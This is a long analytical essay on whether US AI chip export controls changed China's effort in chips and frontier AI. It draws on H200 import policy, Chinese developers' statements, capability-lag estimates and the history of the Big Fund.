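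Beijing went further in May with a new import ban on "some Nvidia chips", which Semafor took as a sign of China's determination to make its own. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* identifies only one banned product, the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that AI developers had also been buying. Customs officials reportedly added it to their list of banned goods on 15 May, the week Trump and Huang visited China. Trump said afterwards that China had chosen not to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

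Chinese officials later let in some H200s. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that companies could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but that Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. By November 2026, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending permission to cross the border.

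The figure of 600,000 comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with other numbers. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong. If so, nearly all of the 600,000 arrived in less than four months. At about $27,000 each, the price implied by the January orders, they would be worth $16 billion. Yet Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller than the sources believed.

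The refusal is better documented than its size. Nvidia said in an August filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s, so the absence of deliveries since then is no further evidence of Beijing's position. Nvidia gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had refused most deliveries by then.

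### Other reasons to refuse

A government that wants to race harder in chips might well reject a foreign rival's products. But a government might also reject them to gain leverage in negotiations, to avoid surveillance, or to protect local producers, as it would have done without controls.

Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, and within months Washington offered a chip six times as powerful, which supports the bargaining explanation. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that Nvidia could not sell China degraded chips because "They won't accept that" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). But Nvidia's lobbying or the trade talks may have mattered more than China's refusal. If Beijing was holding out for a better offer on the H200, it had gained little by November. It had kept the restrictions through Trump's visit in May, when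 a concession would have been easy to trade.

Beijing's fear of surveillance has some basis, but it does not explain the pattern of its restrictions very well. American politicians have proposed that exported chips report their location, and every H200 for China must pass through the United States for testing. But if officials believed that the H200 had a back door, they would be unlikely to let the largest internet companies train models on it, and making those companies buy a Huawei chip as well would not remove the back door.

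Protecting local producers better explains why Beijing would keep inference for Chinese chips and ration H200s for training. Domestic makers get the work their chips can already do, while the H200s cover the training they can't yet do well. But this protection counts as escalation only if the controls led Beijing to protect its chipmakers more than it otherwise would have. China already had funds and targets for building its own chip industry long before 2022.

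The change in Beijing's behaviour is some evidence that the controls mattered. Beijing had the same ambition before 2022, but it let Nvidia take about 95 per cent of the market for advanced AI chips, by Huang's estimate. Now it blocks chips that its own companies have ordered. However, it accepted the H20 for more than a year under the controls and turned against it only in the summer of 2025. By then Washington had shown that it could ban a permitted chip overnight, which supports Castro's argument. But Huawei was also shipping hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which made it much easier to refuse Nvidia's. With a substitute available, Beijing might have refused them even without the controls.

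CSIS is too confident that the controls caused Chinese companies to shift to domestic suppliers. For older types of chip, it gives three reasons why these companies buy at home: they fear future controls, their government tells them to, and Chinese products have become more competitive. Only the first comes directly from US policy. CSIS also acknowledges that nobody has comprehensive data on how fast China is replacing foreign chips.

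### When the state refuses what its firms want

The Chinese government and Chinese firms have wanted different things, so it is hard to say who the laggard is. The firms ordered 2 million H200s. When they could not get them, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to CNA. Other firms turned to middlemen. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

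Firms that had given up on competing would not pay such prices. Some of the demand must come from running existing services, so the buyers may not all be trying to build frontier models, but the H200's main attraction over Chinese chips is that it can train models. Alibaba has also developed its own AI chips while asking to buy Nvidia's, so a single firm can be in both races.

The state does not look discouraged either, but it is giving up computing power now in the hope of having more later. The Institute for Progress had projected that Chinese firms would be able to rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad at the end of 2026, The Straits Times reports. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so if there really were 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing was keeping out more than half as much computing power as its firms were projected to be able to rent abroad.

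We can use the lottery contest from the previous section to see when this would be worth it. With a prize of 100 and an American cost of 1, China's expected profit was 11.1 at a cost of 2, 20.7 at a cost of 1.2 and 25 at a cost of 1. Suppose that these are yearly profits, that H200s would lower China's cost from 2 to 1.2, and that good domestic chips would lower it to 1. Suppose too that those domestic chips would take three years to arrive if Beijing refuses H200s, but six if it buys them, because Chinese chipmakers would lose customers to Nvidia. Over six years, China would earn 108 by refusing (three years at 11.1 and three at 25) and 124 by buying (six years at 20.7), so under these assumptions Beijing should buy.

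That changes if Washington might cut off the supply. If it does so after four years, returning China's cost to 2, buying earns only 105, and an earlier cut-off would reduce that further. These numbers are invented, and they make buying look riskier than it is, since the chips China had already bought would keep working. But they show why refusing to buy can make sense for a government that distrusts the supplier, even though it can be a serious mistake for one that does not. In practice, the H200 permission lasted ten months before Nvidia stopped shipping.

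A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI, speaking anonymously to The Straits Times, described the choice in similar terms. He said of the new American curbs that "we would rather see them as giving us a window period to grow ourselves". The remark is weak evidence because a government adviser has reason to sound determined, but it matches what Beijing had already done despite some harm to its own companies.

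Beijing's refusal also weakens the case for the policy that Huang and Castro recommend. They want America to sell more chips so that China stays dependent and its chipmakers lose their guaranteed market. Some Trump administration officials, led by the president's AI adviser David Sacks, used this argument for the H200, saying that sales would discourage Huawei from trying to catch up. This is the discouragement effect applied to China's chipmakers instead of its model developers, and it cannot work if Beijing won't let the chips in. Castro notes that Chinese agencies often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington relaxes the rules. That supports his claim that the controls hardened Chinese attitudes, but it also makes his remedy less likely to work.

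Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues instead that selling chips to China just gives it a boost while it develops its own industry. "They are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another," he wrote in January 2026. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest too. If he is right about China's determination, the controls did not cause most of its effort in chips, and lifting them would not reduce that effort.

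The split between state and firms also makes it harder to measure how far the controls have slowed Chinese AI. If a Chinese developer had too few H200s to train its next model in the summer of 2026, the immediate obstacle may have been Chinese officials, because the US government had already permitted the sales. But the US controls may have led those officials to distrust Nvidia's chips.

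## The view that controls hold China back and reduce its effort at the frontier

Arguments that the controls are working often claim both that Chinese developers have less compute than they otherwise would, which is constraint, and that they have therefore lowered their aims, which may be discouragement. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), for example, reported that the controls were forcing Chinese companies to put serving customers ahead of long-term research. That could describe a shortage of chips or a decision about how to use them. Having less compute does not imply having lower aims, because a developer that plans only the models it has the chips to train may be as ambitious as ever.

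### Fewer chips, but competitive models

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller makes a careful case that the controls have constrained China. He starts with what China would have had without them. The most advanced chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light, cost more than $100 million each and come from a single Dutch company, ASML. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first one in 2019 if Washington had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. Miller thinks SMIC would then have bought many more, with Beijing's help, and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC.

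US congressional testimony put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 AI chips, whereas China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024. Miller says Huawei's largest supplier was a shell company that illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC. The 200,000 figure is a doubtful measure of what Huawei could sell, because IDC later counted more than 300,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of 2025 alone, though Huawei may have been using up its TSMC chips. Miller's counterfactual also depends on a decision made three years before the AI chip export controls began, so it reflects the combined effect of all restrictions since 2018.

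Miller reached a different conclusion about AI models, judging in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in their quality. He thought the controls might have made it harder to serve large numbers of users, since DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after releasing it in January 2025. Yet media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were unused, many in data centres that state-owned companies ran badly. China's total number of chips is therefore a poor guide to how many DeepSeek or Alibaba could use.

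DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. He was complaining about a constraint, since he wanted more chips and could pay for them.

More recent supporters of the controls also base their case on compute. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, former US official David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, in significant part because of the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a two-part strategy in which the controls restrict China's compute while American industrial policy expands America's own. That strategy could succeed even if China never stopped trying to compete.

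### What Chinese developers said about their chances

The best-known evidence of low morale comes from AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20 per cent and called that "already very optimistic", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

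Other accounts differ slightly. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent". Business Today, citing Bloomberg, describes the event as overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs, which is narrower than the moderator's question.

Lin said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He said American companies put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while his own team used the vast majority of its compute just to deliver what customers needed. Lin was mainly describing a constraint, but Alibaba still chooses how to divide its scarce chips. It could turn some customers away and give their compute to researchers. It would have less reason to do so if it thought that research had little chance of overtaking the Americans. But it would also keep those customers if it simply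 wanted the revenue.

A laggard with a 20 per cent chance of winning still has reason to compete. In the lottery contest described earlier, that is its chance when each unit of effort costs it four times as much as the leader's. It still spends 16, compared with 25 when the two sides are equal. Its effort falls from 25 units to 4. The higher price alone would reduce it to 6.25, and its worse chances account for the rest of the fall.

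Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said that the gap with the United States might be widening. He said Chinese developers felt they had caught up because they were releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, while most American models were closed. But he also said that Zhipu would keep scaling up its models in 2026 and try new designs, and he urged the audience to persist.

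Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more hopeful. He thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was "quite high", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he considered three to five years a realistic time to catch up. His conditions included better access to chipmaking machines, more business customers willing to pay, and more researchers willing to take risks. US controls affect access to the machines far more than the other two conditions.

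Some of the pessimism may have been a bid for state support. Tang said the government might be able to help researchers like Lin spend less time on delivery work, and the moderator closed by calling for more capital and compute. People who want help have a reason to say both that they are behind and that they could still win, which is roughly what Tang said. However, Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier, so Tang also had a reason not to tell investors that the gap was growing. Lin acknowledged that speakers at such an event are not supposed to be negative about everything. Both men were probably describing the situation as they saw it, with some lobbying in Tang's case, and neither said he intended to stop.

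### What their companies did next

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu's market value had grown from $7 billion at its listing to about $65 billion by July, and the company planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital. GLM-5.5 was due in November.

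The evidence on Alibaba and Tencent is weaker. Both ordered less powerful Nvidia cards when they could not get H200s, but they could use the less powerful cards to serve customers as well as to train models.

Moonshot AI, whose founder Yang Zhilin also spoke at the conference, announced Kimi K3 in July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Larger models generally take more compute to train, so Moonshot does not seem to have lowered its aims, although the parameter count is not enough to determine how much compute it used.

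DeepSeek did not attend AGI-Next, but it is the clearest case of a Chinese company still aiming for the frontier. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analyses leaked minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang, and investors. Liang told them that the vast majority of the company's resources would go into finding the limits of machine intelligence, and that it had even considered closing its consumer products. He had reason to sound ambitious while raising money, so his own investment is more convincing evidence. He put in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion), nearly half of DeepSeek's first outside funding round, according to the South China Morning Post, although this also helped him keep control.

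Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek then suspended its second funding round, days after comments about US-Chinese competition widely attributed to Liang went viral. ChinaTalk attributes the suspension to Liang's anger about the leak, though an observer who knew only about the suspension might take it for a loss of ambition.

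DeepSeek and Alibaba face the same controls but use their chips very differently, so the controls alone cannot explain why Alibaba's researchers get so little compute. The comparison is imperfect because Alibaba has a large cloud business to supply. DeepSeek may also have a milder chip shortage than its rivals, since Liang reportedly told investors that the company could get some "noncompliant" chips.

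### Whether China has chosen a different aim

Some observers think Chinese companies are not trying to build the strongest model. In *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, the consultants Ngai and Leung (2026) argue that American companies are spending enormous sums in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese companies are making cheap, open models and trying to get them used throughout the economy.

There is good evidence that Chinese models are cheap and widely used. Ngai and Leung report that DeepSeek's output cost about a twentieth as much as ChatGPT's in late 2025. Liu cites a study by OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent of use in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent at their peak in 2025. The study covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so Chinese open models' share of all AI use is probably smaller.

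Beijing's "AI+" plan of August 2025 also seems to support this view, but only weakly. Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, told a Davos panel that the plan mentions neither AGI nor chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* (2026). The plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Because it is about spreading AI, leaving out chips obviously does not mean that Beijing has lost interest in them, and leaving out AGI is equally weak evidence that it has lost interest in AGI.

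Much of the preference for cheap, open models would probably exist without the controls. Jenny Xiao, a venture capitalist, told Liu that Chinese consumers and companies do not pay for software. Ngai and Leung estimate that China's software market is about a quarter the size of America's. They quote the investor Jun Xu, who argues that the money to be made from AI depends on the cost of white-collar labour, which is lower in China. Cloud companies such as Alibaba also have a reason to give models away, because customers then rent computers to run them. Meta released its Llama models openly in 2023, even though export controls did not limit its supply of chips.

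The controls also give developers reasons to build efficient models and release them openly. Scarce chips make efficiency more valuable, and an analyst at the research firm Omdia told Liu that other companies could keep using a developer's open models even if Washington sanctioned the developer. Tight funding could be another cause, and it may or may not result from the controls. China's economy has slowed, but investors may also avoid a developer that cannot buy chips.

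The controls seem to have influenced what DeepSeek's researchers worked on, but the company changed its methods while still competing to build stronger models. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noticed that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow links between them, which the 2022 rule left on sale. CSIS explains that American companies also keep finding ways to train models with less compute, and then use the compute they save to train better ones.

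A cheap model can therefore be a step towards a strong one. Zhipu and Moonshot publish their models openly and still compare them with the best American ones. The "different aim" reading better fits a company like 01.AI, which started out developing models in 2023 and soon moved into AI agents for businesses. There is little evidence that the developers still at the Chinese frontier have changed their aim, and nobody has worked out how much of any change is due to the controls and how much to a market where customers pay little.

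### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of China's lag range from almost nothing to more than a year, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American score. CAISI also combines several tests, some unpublished, and looks for the American model with the most similar results. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index compares the performance of the two countries' best models at one point in time.

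| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to late 2025 | China 7 months behind on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models from any country, since January 2026 | Open models 4 months behind on average, or 8 points |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, June 2026 | Similar to a model 6 months older overall and 4 months older in cyber skills |
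| UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) | Kimi K3 and the best US models in a simulated 32-step attack, July 2026 | Step 17 on average, against 28.5 |
| Caixin Global | Best US and Chinese models, Stanford's 2026 report | 2.7 per cent apart |

The 2.7 per cent gap and the lags of several months can both be correct. When two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores are close even if one is much more capable. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 90.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the unpublished test is probably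 the better guide to programming ability.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so it may have an interest in finding that China is behind. But its estimates are close to those of Epoch AI, which has no part in the controls. Developers report better results for their own models. According to scaling01, Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests.

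In the joint British and American tests, the gap was larger on the hardest cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier and reached step 11 of the simulated attack. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests and did not estimate the lag in months.

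### Why the lag does not measure effort

A lag measured in months depends on how fast the leader moves. Since September 2024, the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while models without step-by-step reasoning have gained 6. If a Chinese developer kept improving by 6 points a year while the Americans sped up from 6 to 14, it would fall 8 points further behind every year without reducing its effort. The conversion from points to months also changes. Epoch AI equates an 8-point gap in 2026 with four months, but at 14 points a year the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points.

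The scores themselves are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max a score of 145.3, with a plausible range of 139.8 to 153.2. At the frontier's recent pace, that range represents more than 11 months of progress, longer than the average Chinese lag.

Better methods can hide a shortage of chips. CSIS cites estimates that the compute available to AI grows 4.6-fold a year and that better methods triple what developers can do with it each year, for a combined annual gain of 13.8-fold. A Chinese developer with a tenth of an American rival's compute and equally good methods, improving at that rate, would reach the rival's present level in about ten and a half months. With a hundredth of the compute, it would take 21 months.

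Lin's estimate of the compute gap therefore implies a lag of between 10.5 and 21 months, while most measured lags are between 4 and 8 months. By the same calculation, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only 4.6 to one. The calculation is rough, and the gap in training compute may be smaller than the gap in total compute that Lin described. But Chinese developers may also have shortened the lag by finding better methods, which takes a great deal of effort, or by copying from their rivals, which takes less.

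One way of copying is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks. American developers put safeguards on their public models to block such requests, so there would be fewer answers to copy. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in cyber skills than overall, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Distillation may still have helped both models, but the test results cannot show how much.

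The lag also responds slowly to changes in effort, because chips last for years. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first controls. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Its success in early 2025 owed much to chips that were available under looser rules. A Chinese developer that became discouraged and stopped buying chips today could likewise keep releasing competitive models for a year or more.

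## The view that China's course was set before the controls

Much of what observers call China's response to the AI chip export controls was in Chinese plans years before October 2022. If Beijing is simply carrying out those plans, its spending on chips is evidence of neither escalation nor discouragement. CSIS's *Export Controls*, a column from soon after the first controls, described China as an adversary that had "already made up its mind to go it alone technologically".

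### What Beijing had planned by 2022

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the chip industry. The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) translates the targets. By 2020, sales were to grow by more than 20 per cent a year, and Chinese factories were to mass-produce chips at 16 or 14 nanometres (nm), where smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. By 2030, a group of Chinese companies was to join the world's top tier. The American law firm King & Spalding, in *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016), read the guidelines as also setting a goal for China to produce half the chips it used by 2020.

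Along with the guidelines, the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. DIGITIMES reported a planned size of 120 billion yuan, and Fortune (2024) reported that the fund raised 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion).

The State Council complained in Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy it published in May 2015, that the country's core technologies were "highly dependent on foreign countries" (translated in CSET's *Made in China 2025*). The strategy's best-known target is 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2025. USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan* describes this target as covering critical basic components in several industries, including aerospace and railways, although people often quote it as a target for chips.

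An advisory committee under a vice premier set out the chip targets in a more detailed roadmap in September 2015, which CSET translated as *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020). The committee expected domestic chips to meet 49 per cent of Chinese demand in 2020 and 75 per cent in 2030. It also wanted Chinese toolmakers to supply half of the equipment for 20–14 nm production, the same domestic share that Beijing now requires of new chip plants. It advised the government to enlarge the Big Fund or to "establish phase II and phase III funds".

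Plans for AI followed the same pattern. DigiChina's *China's ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) sets targets for the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, when China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Those targets imply growth of 20 to 22 per cent a year, so an AI industry growing at that rate today would only be keeping to the 2017 schedule. The State Council also listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses that year.

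In February 2022, in the last big programme before the controls, China's State Council announced eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters, mostly to move computing from the crowded east to the west. Caixin's *China Unveils Vast Plan to Build Regional Data Center Clusters* (2022) explains that Beijing wanted to steer infrastructure spending towards new sources of growth. An official quoted in China Daily's *Western regions to gain computing power* expected investment of 400 billion yuan a year. Yicai's *China’s New National Data Center Clusters Spur Investment of Over USD29.8 Billion* reports that later that year another official forecast more than 3 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, nearly twice that annual rate. Both forecasts show that Beijing already expected a data-centre boom before Washington restricted AI chip exports, though neither is a record of spending.

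### Why Beijing's first reaction looked muted

Gregory Allen's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (CSIS, 2023) makes the fullest case for continuity. In the first months after the October 2022 controls, China complained through diplomatic channels and brought a case at the World Trade Organization. It reportedly considered new chip subsidies of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), but Bloomberg reported in January 2023 that the plan was on pause. Allen thinks this looked mild partly because China's real response had been under way for years. A senior American official told him that China's effort to remove American and allied technology from its chip supply chain "was already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten.

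A few quiet months can have other causes. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* pointed out that the Communist Party's congress opened days after the controls were announced. Paul Triolo told the South China Morning Post that officials were probably still working out how the controls would affect important companies, and the newspaper suggested that officials and executives might disagree about how to respond. Allen himself accepts that major policies take time. By the spring of 2023, Beijing had opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips.

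The paused subsidy is more informative, because a government that wanted to escalate had a plan to do so and held it back. But another American official told Allen that chip subsidies already exceeded what the industry could productively absorb. If so, even a government determined to try harder would have gained little by spending more, and flat spending would not rule out escalation. Both officials worked for the government that imposed the controls, and it suited them to say that China could hardly have reacted more strongly anyway.

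Long-running projects that began before the controls provide firmer evidence for this view. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a Chinese-made 7 nm chip, and Chinese state media presented it as proof that American sanctions had failed. But SMIC had been working on the manufacturing process since at least early 2020, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, and was selling simpler 7 nm chips by July 2022. SMIC kept improving the process after the controls began, so the phone shows that the controls failed to stop this work, but not that they caused it.

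### Which controls came first

Allen argues that American policy did influence China's course, but through an action that came before the chip controls. In April 2018 the United States barred ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American chips. ZTE had illegally sold equipment to Iran and then broken the terms of its settlement with the US government. It could not build its products without those chips, and within months it was close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it at Xi Jinping's personal request.

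Three months after the ban, the science ministry's newspaper published a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them directly related to chips. In November 2018 Xi said that foreign protectionism was forcing China onto the road of self-reliance, a phrase that state media removed from their international editions. Chinese technology companies began to stockpile foreign chips and machines. The government shifted its subsidies away from profitable products and towards replacing foreign technology. In July 2020 it exempted most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes, in some sectors for as long as ten years.

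Washington restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019 and tightened the rules twice in 2020. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 per cent in 2021. But the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, had already complained in May 2020 that Huawei was stepping up its efforts to replace American technology. The memory chipmaker YMTC was also working to remove American suppliers from its supply chain before the 2022 controls. By May 2021, more than 800 of its staff had been doing this full-time for two years, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites.

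How much China has escalated therefore depends on the starting date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would have spent 20 a year on chips without any American restrictions, that the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei raised this to 40, and that the October 2022 controls raised it to 45. The 2022 controls then caused an increase of 5, while all the American restrictions together caused an increase of 25. It could be true both that the 2022 controls changed little and that American pressure more than doubled China's spending.

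Allen concludes from this that if Beijing had already decided it could never trust American suppliers, the Biden administration had little left to lose by imposing stricter controls. This is partly consistent with Castro's argument that American restrictions push China towards self-sufficiency, but Allen dates most of the push to before 2022.

The argument has two weaknesses. The 2015 roadmap already gave national security as a motive for making chips at home, so ZTE made that motive more urgent but did not create it. Allen also says that after ZTE, Beijing considered harsher American measures inevitable. Some of its spending between 2018 and 2022 may therefore have been a response to controls it expected, and treating that spending as unrelated to the 2022 controls would understate their influence.

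### Whether the third chip fund breaks the trend

If China was only continuing its earlier policy, its spending after 2022 should follow the earlier trend. The Big Fund allows a rough test, because the government has raised money for it three times.

| Fund | Date | Capital, billion yuan | Increase on the previous fund | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7 | – | Chip start-ups and research |
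| Second | October 2019 | 204.1 | 47% | Domestic capacity and substitutes for foreign technology |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 | 69% | Chipmaking equipment, among a wider range of investments |

The timing of the third fund is not evidence that China was responding to the controls. eeNews Europe's *China doubles down on Big Fund with US$47.5 billion third phase* describes the funds as arriving every five years, and the 2015 roadmap had recommended a third one.

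The third fund's size is better evidence. If it had grown by 47 per cent, as the second fund did, it would have reached about 300 billion yuan. It reached 344 billion, which is 44 billion, or 15 per cent, more. If it had instead grown by the same amount in yuan as the second fund, it would have reached 270 billion, and the excess would be about 75 billion. Spread over five years, these two estimates of the excess come to 9 to 15 billion yuan a year ($1.2 billion to $2.1 billion). The subsidy plan that Beijing reportedly paused was worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

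Inflation does not explain why the third fund is above the trend. Chinese consumer prices rose roughly 10 per cent between the first and second funds and 6 per cent between the second and third. After adjusting for inflation, the increases in fund size are 34 and 59 per cent, and the third fund is 19 per cent above the trend. Prices would have had to rise 26 per cent between the second and third funds to make the two real increases equal.

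Unspent money could explain the excess. MNI (2024) gives the 344 billion yuan as registered capital, including 114 billion that six state-owned banks had pledged. Registered capital is what investors have committed, which may be more than they have paid in or the fund has spent on chip companies. If spending fell about 16 per cent short of registered capital, the whole excess would disappear, even after inflation. A gap of that size is plausible, since the first fund raised 16 per cent more than planned.

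Even the direction of the result depends on the source. CSIS puts the first two funds at $21 billion and $35 billion. With Fortune's figure of $47.5 billion for the third, growth would have slowed from 67 to 36 per cent. The $35 billion is probably too high, because Fortune converts the second fund's 204.1 billion yuan to $28.7 billion. But small disagreements like this matter a great deal when the trend consists of a single growth rate.

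That growth rate is also a poor baseline. The second fund came 18 months after the ZTE ban and five months after the restrictions on Huawei, so American pressure may already have enlarged it. Without any American restrictions, China might have raised a much smaller third fund. The third fund is somewhat larger than the earlier trend suggests, but it is not a clear break, and we can't use its size to separate the effect of the 2022 controls from that of the earlier restrictions.

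The change in emphasis may be more informative than the sum. Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III* reports that the third fund gives priority to chipmaking equipment. Foreign suppliers can no longer sell China their most advanced tools, so this is the change we would expect if Beijing were redirecting money in response to the 2022 controls. However, the 2015 roadmap also had targets for equipment, and Beijing had begun to favour substitutes for foreign technology after 2018. Fortune also suggests that recent successes by Chinese chipmakers may have encouraged the government to invest more, a motive that would exist without any controls.

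### The five-year plan and AI Plus

China's 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, made technology self-sufficiency a strategic pillar of national development. The party's Central Committee adopted that wording in October 2020, two years before the controls. The US Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* places the current plan, the 15th, in the same line of policy as Made in China 2025. A demand for self-reliance in the current plan is therefore not a new response to the controls. To find one, we would have to look beyond the plan's wording to how much more money it commits to AI and chips than the last plan did, after inflation, and how much of that money officials go on to spend.

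The AI+ (AI Plus) plan of 2025 also has precedents. Its name echoes the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, under which the government issued an AI plan in 2016 (translated by CSET as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). However, the AI Plus targets do not continue the series set by the 2017 AI plan, which were for the value of the industry in yuan. The main AI Plus targets are adoption rates, which do not measure spending and so cannot show whether it departed from its trend.

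Support for open models also predates the controls, although critics sometimes attribute it to them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Internet Plus encouraged open and collaborative innovation and that the 14th Five-Year Plan encouraged open-source communities. The AI Plus document later called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Both China and the United States had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls tightened.

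### Industries outside the chip controls

Continuity also implies that Chinese industries with similar state support but no chip controls should have grown about as fast. According to The Diplomat (2025), imports met 90 per cent of China's demand for high-end farm machinery in 2022 and 80 per cent in 2024, so the domestic share rose from 10 to 20 per cent. By the CSIS figures given earlier, Chinese chip toolmakers also gained ten percentage points, in one year but from a higher base.

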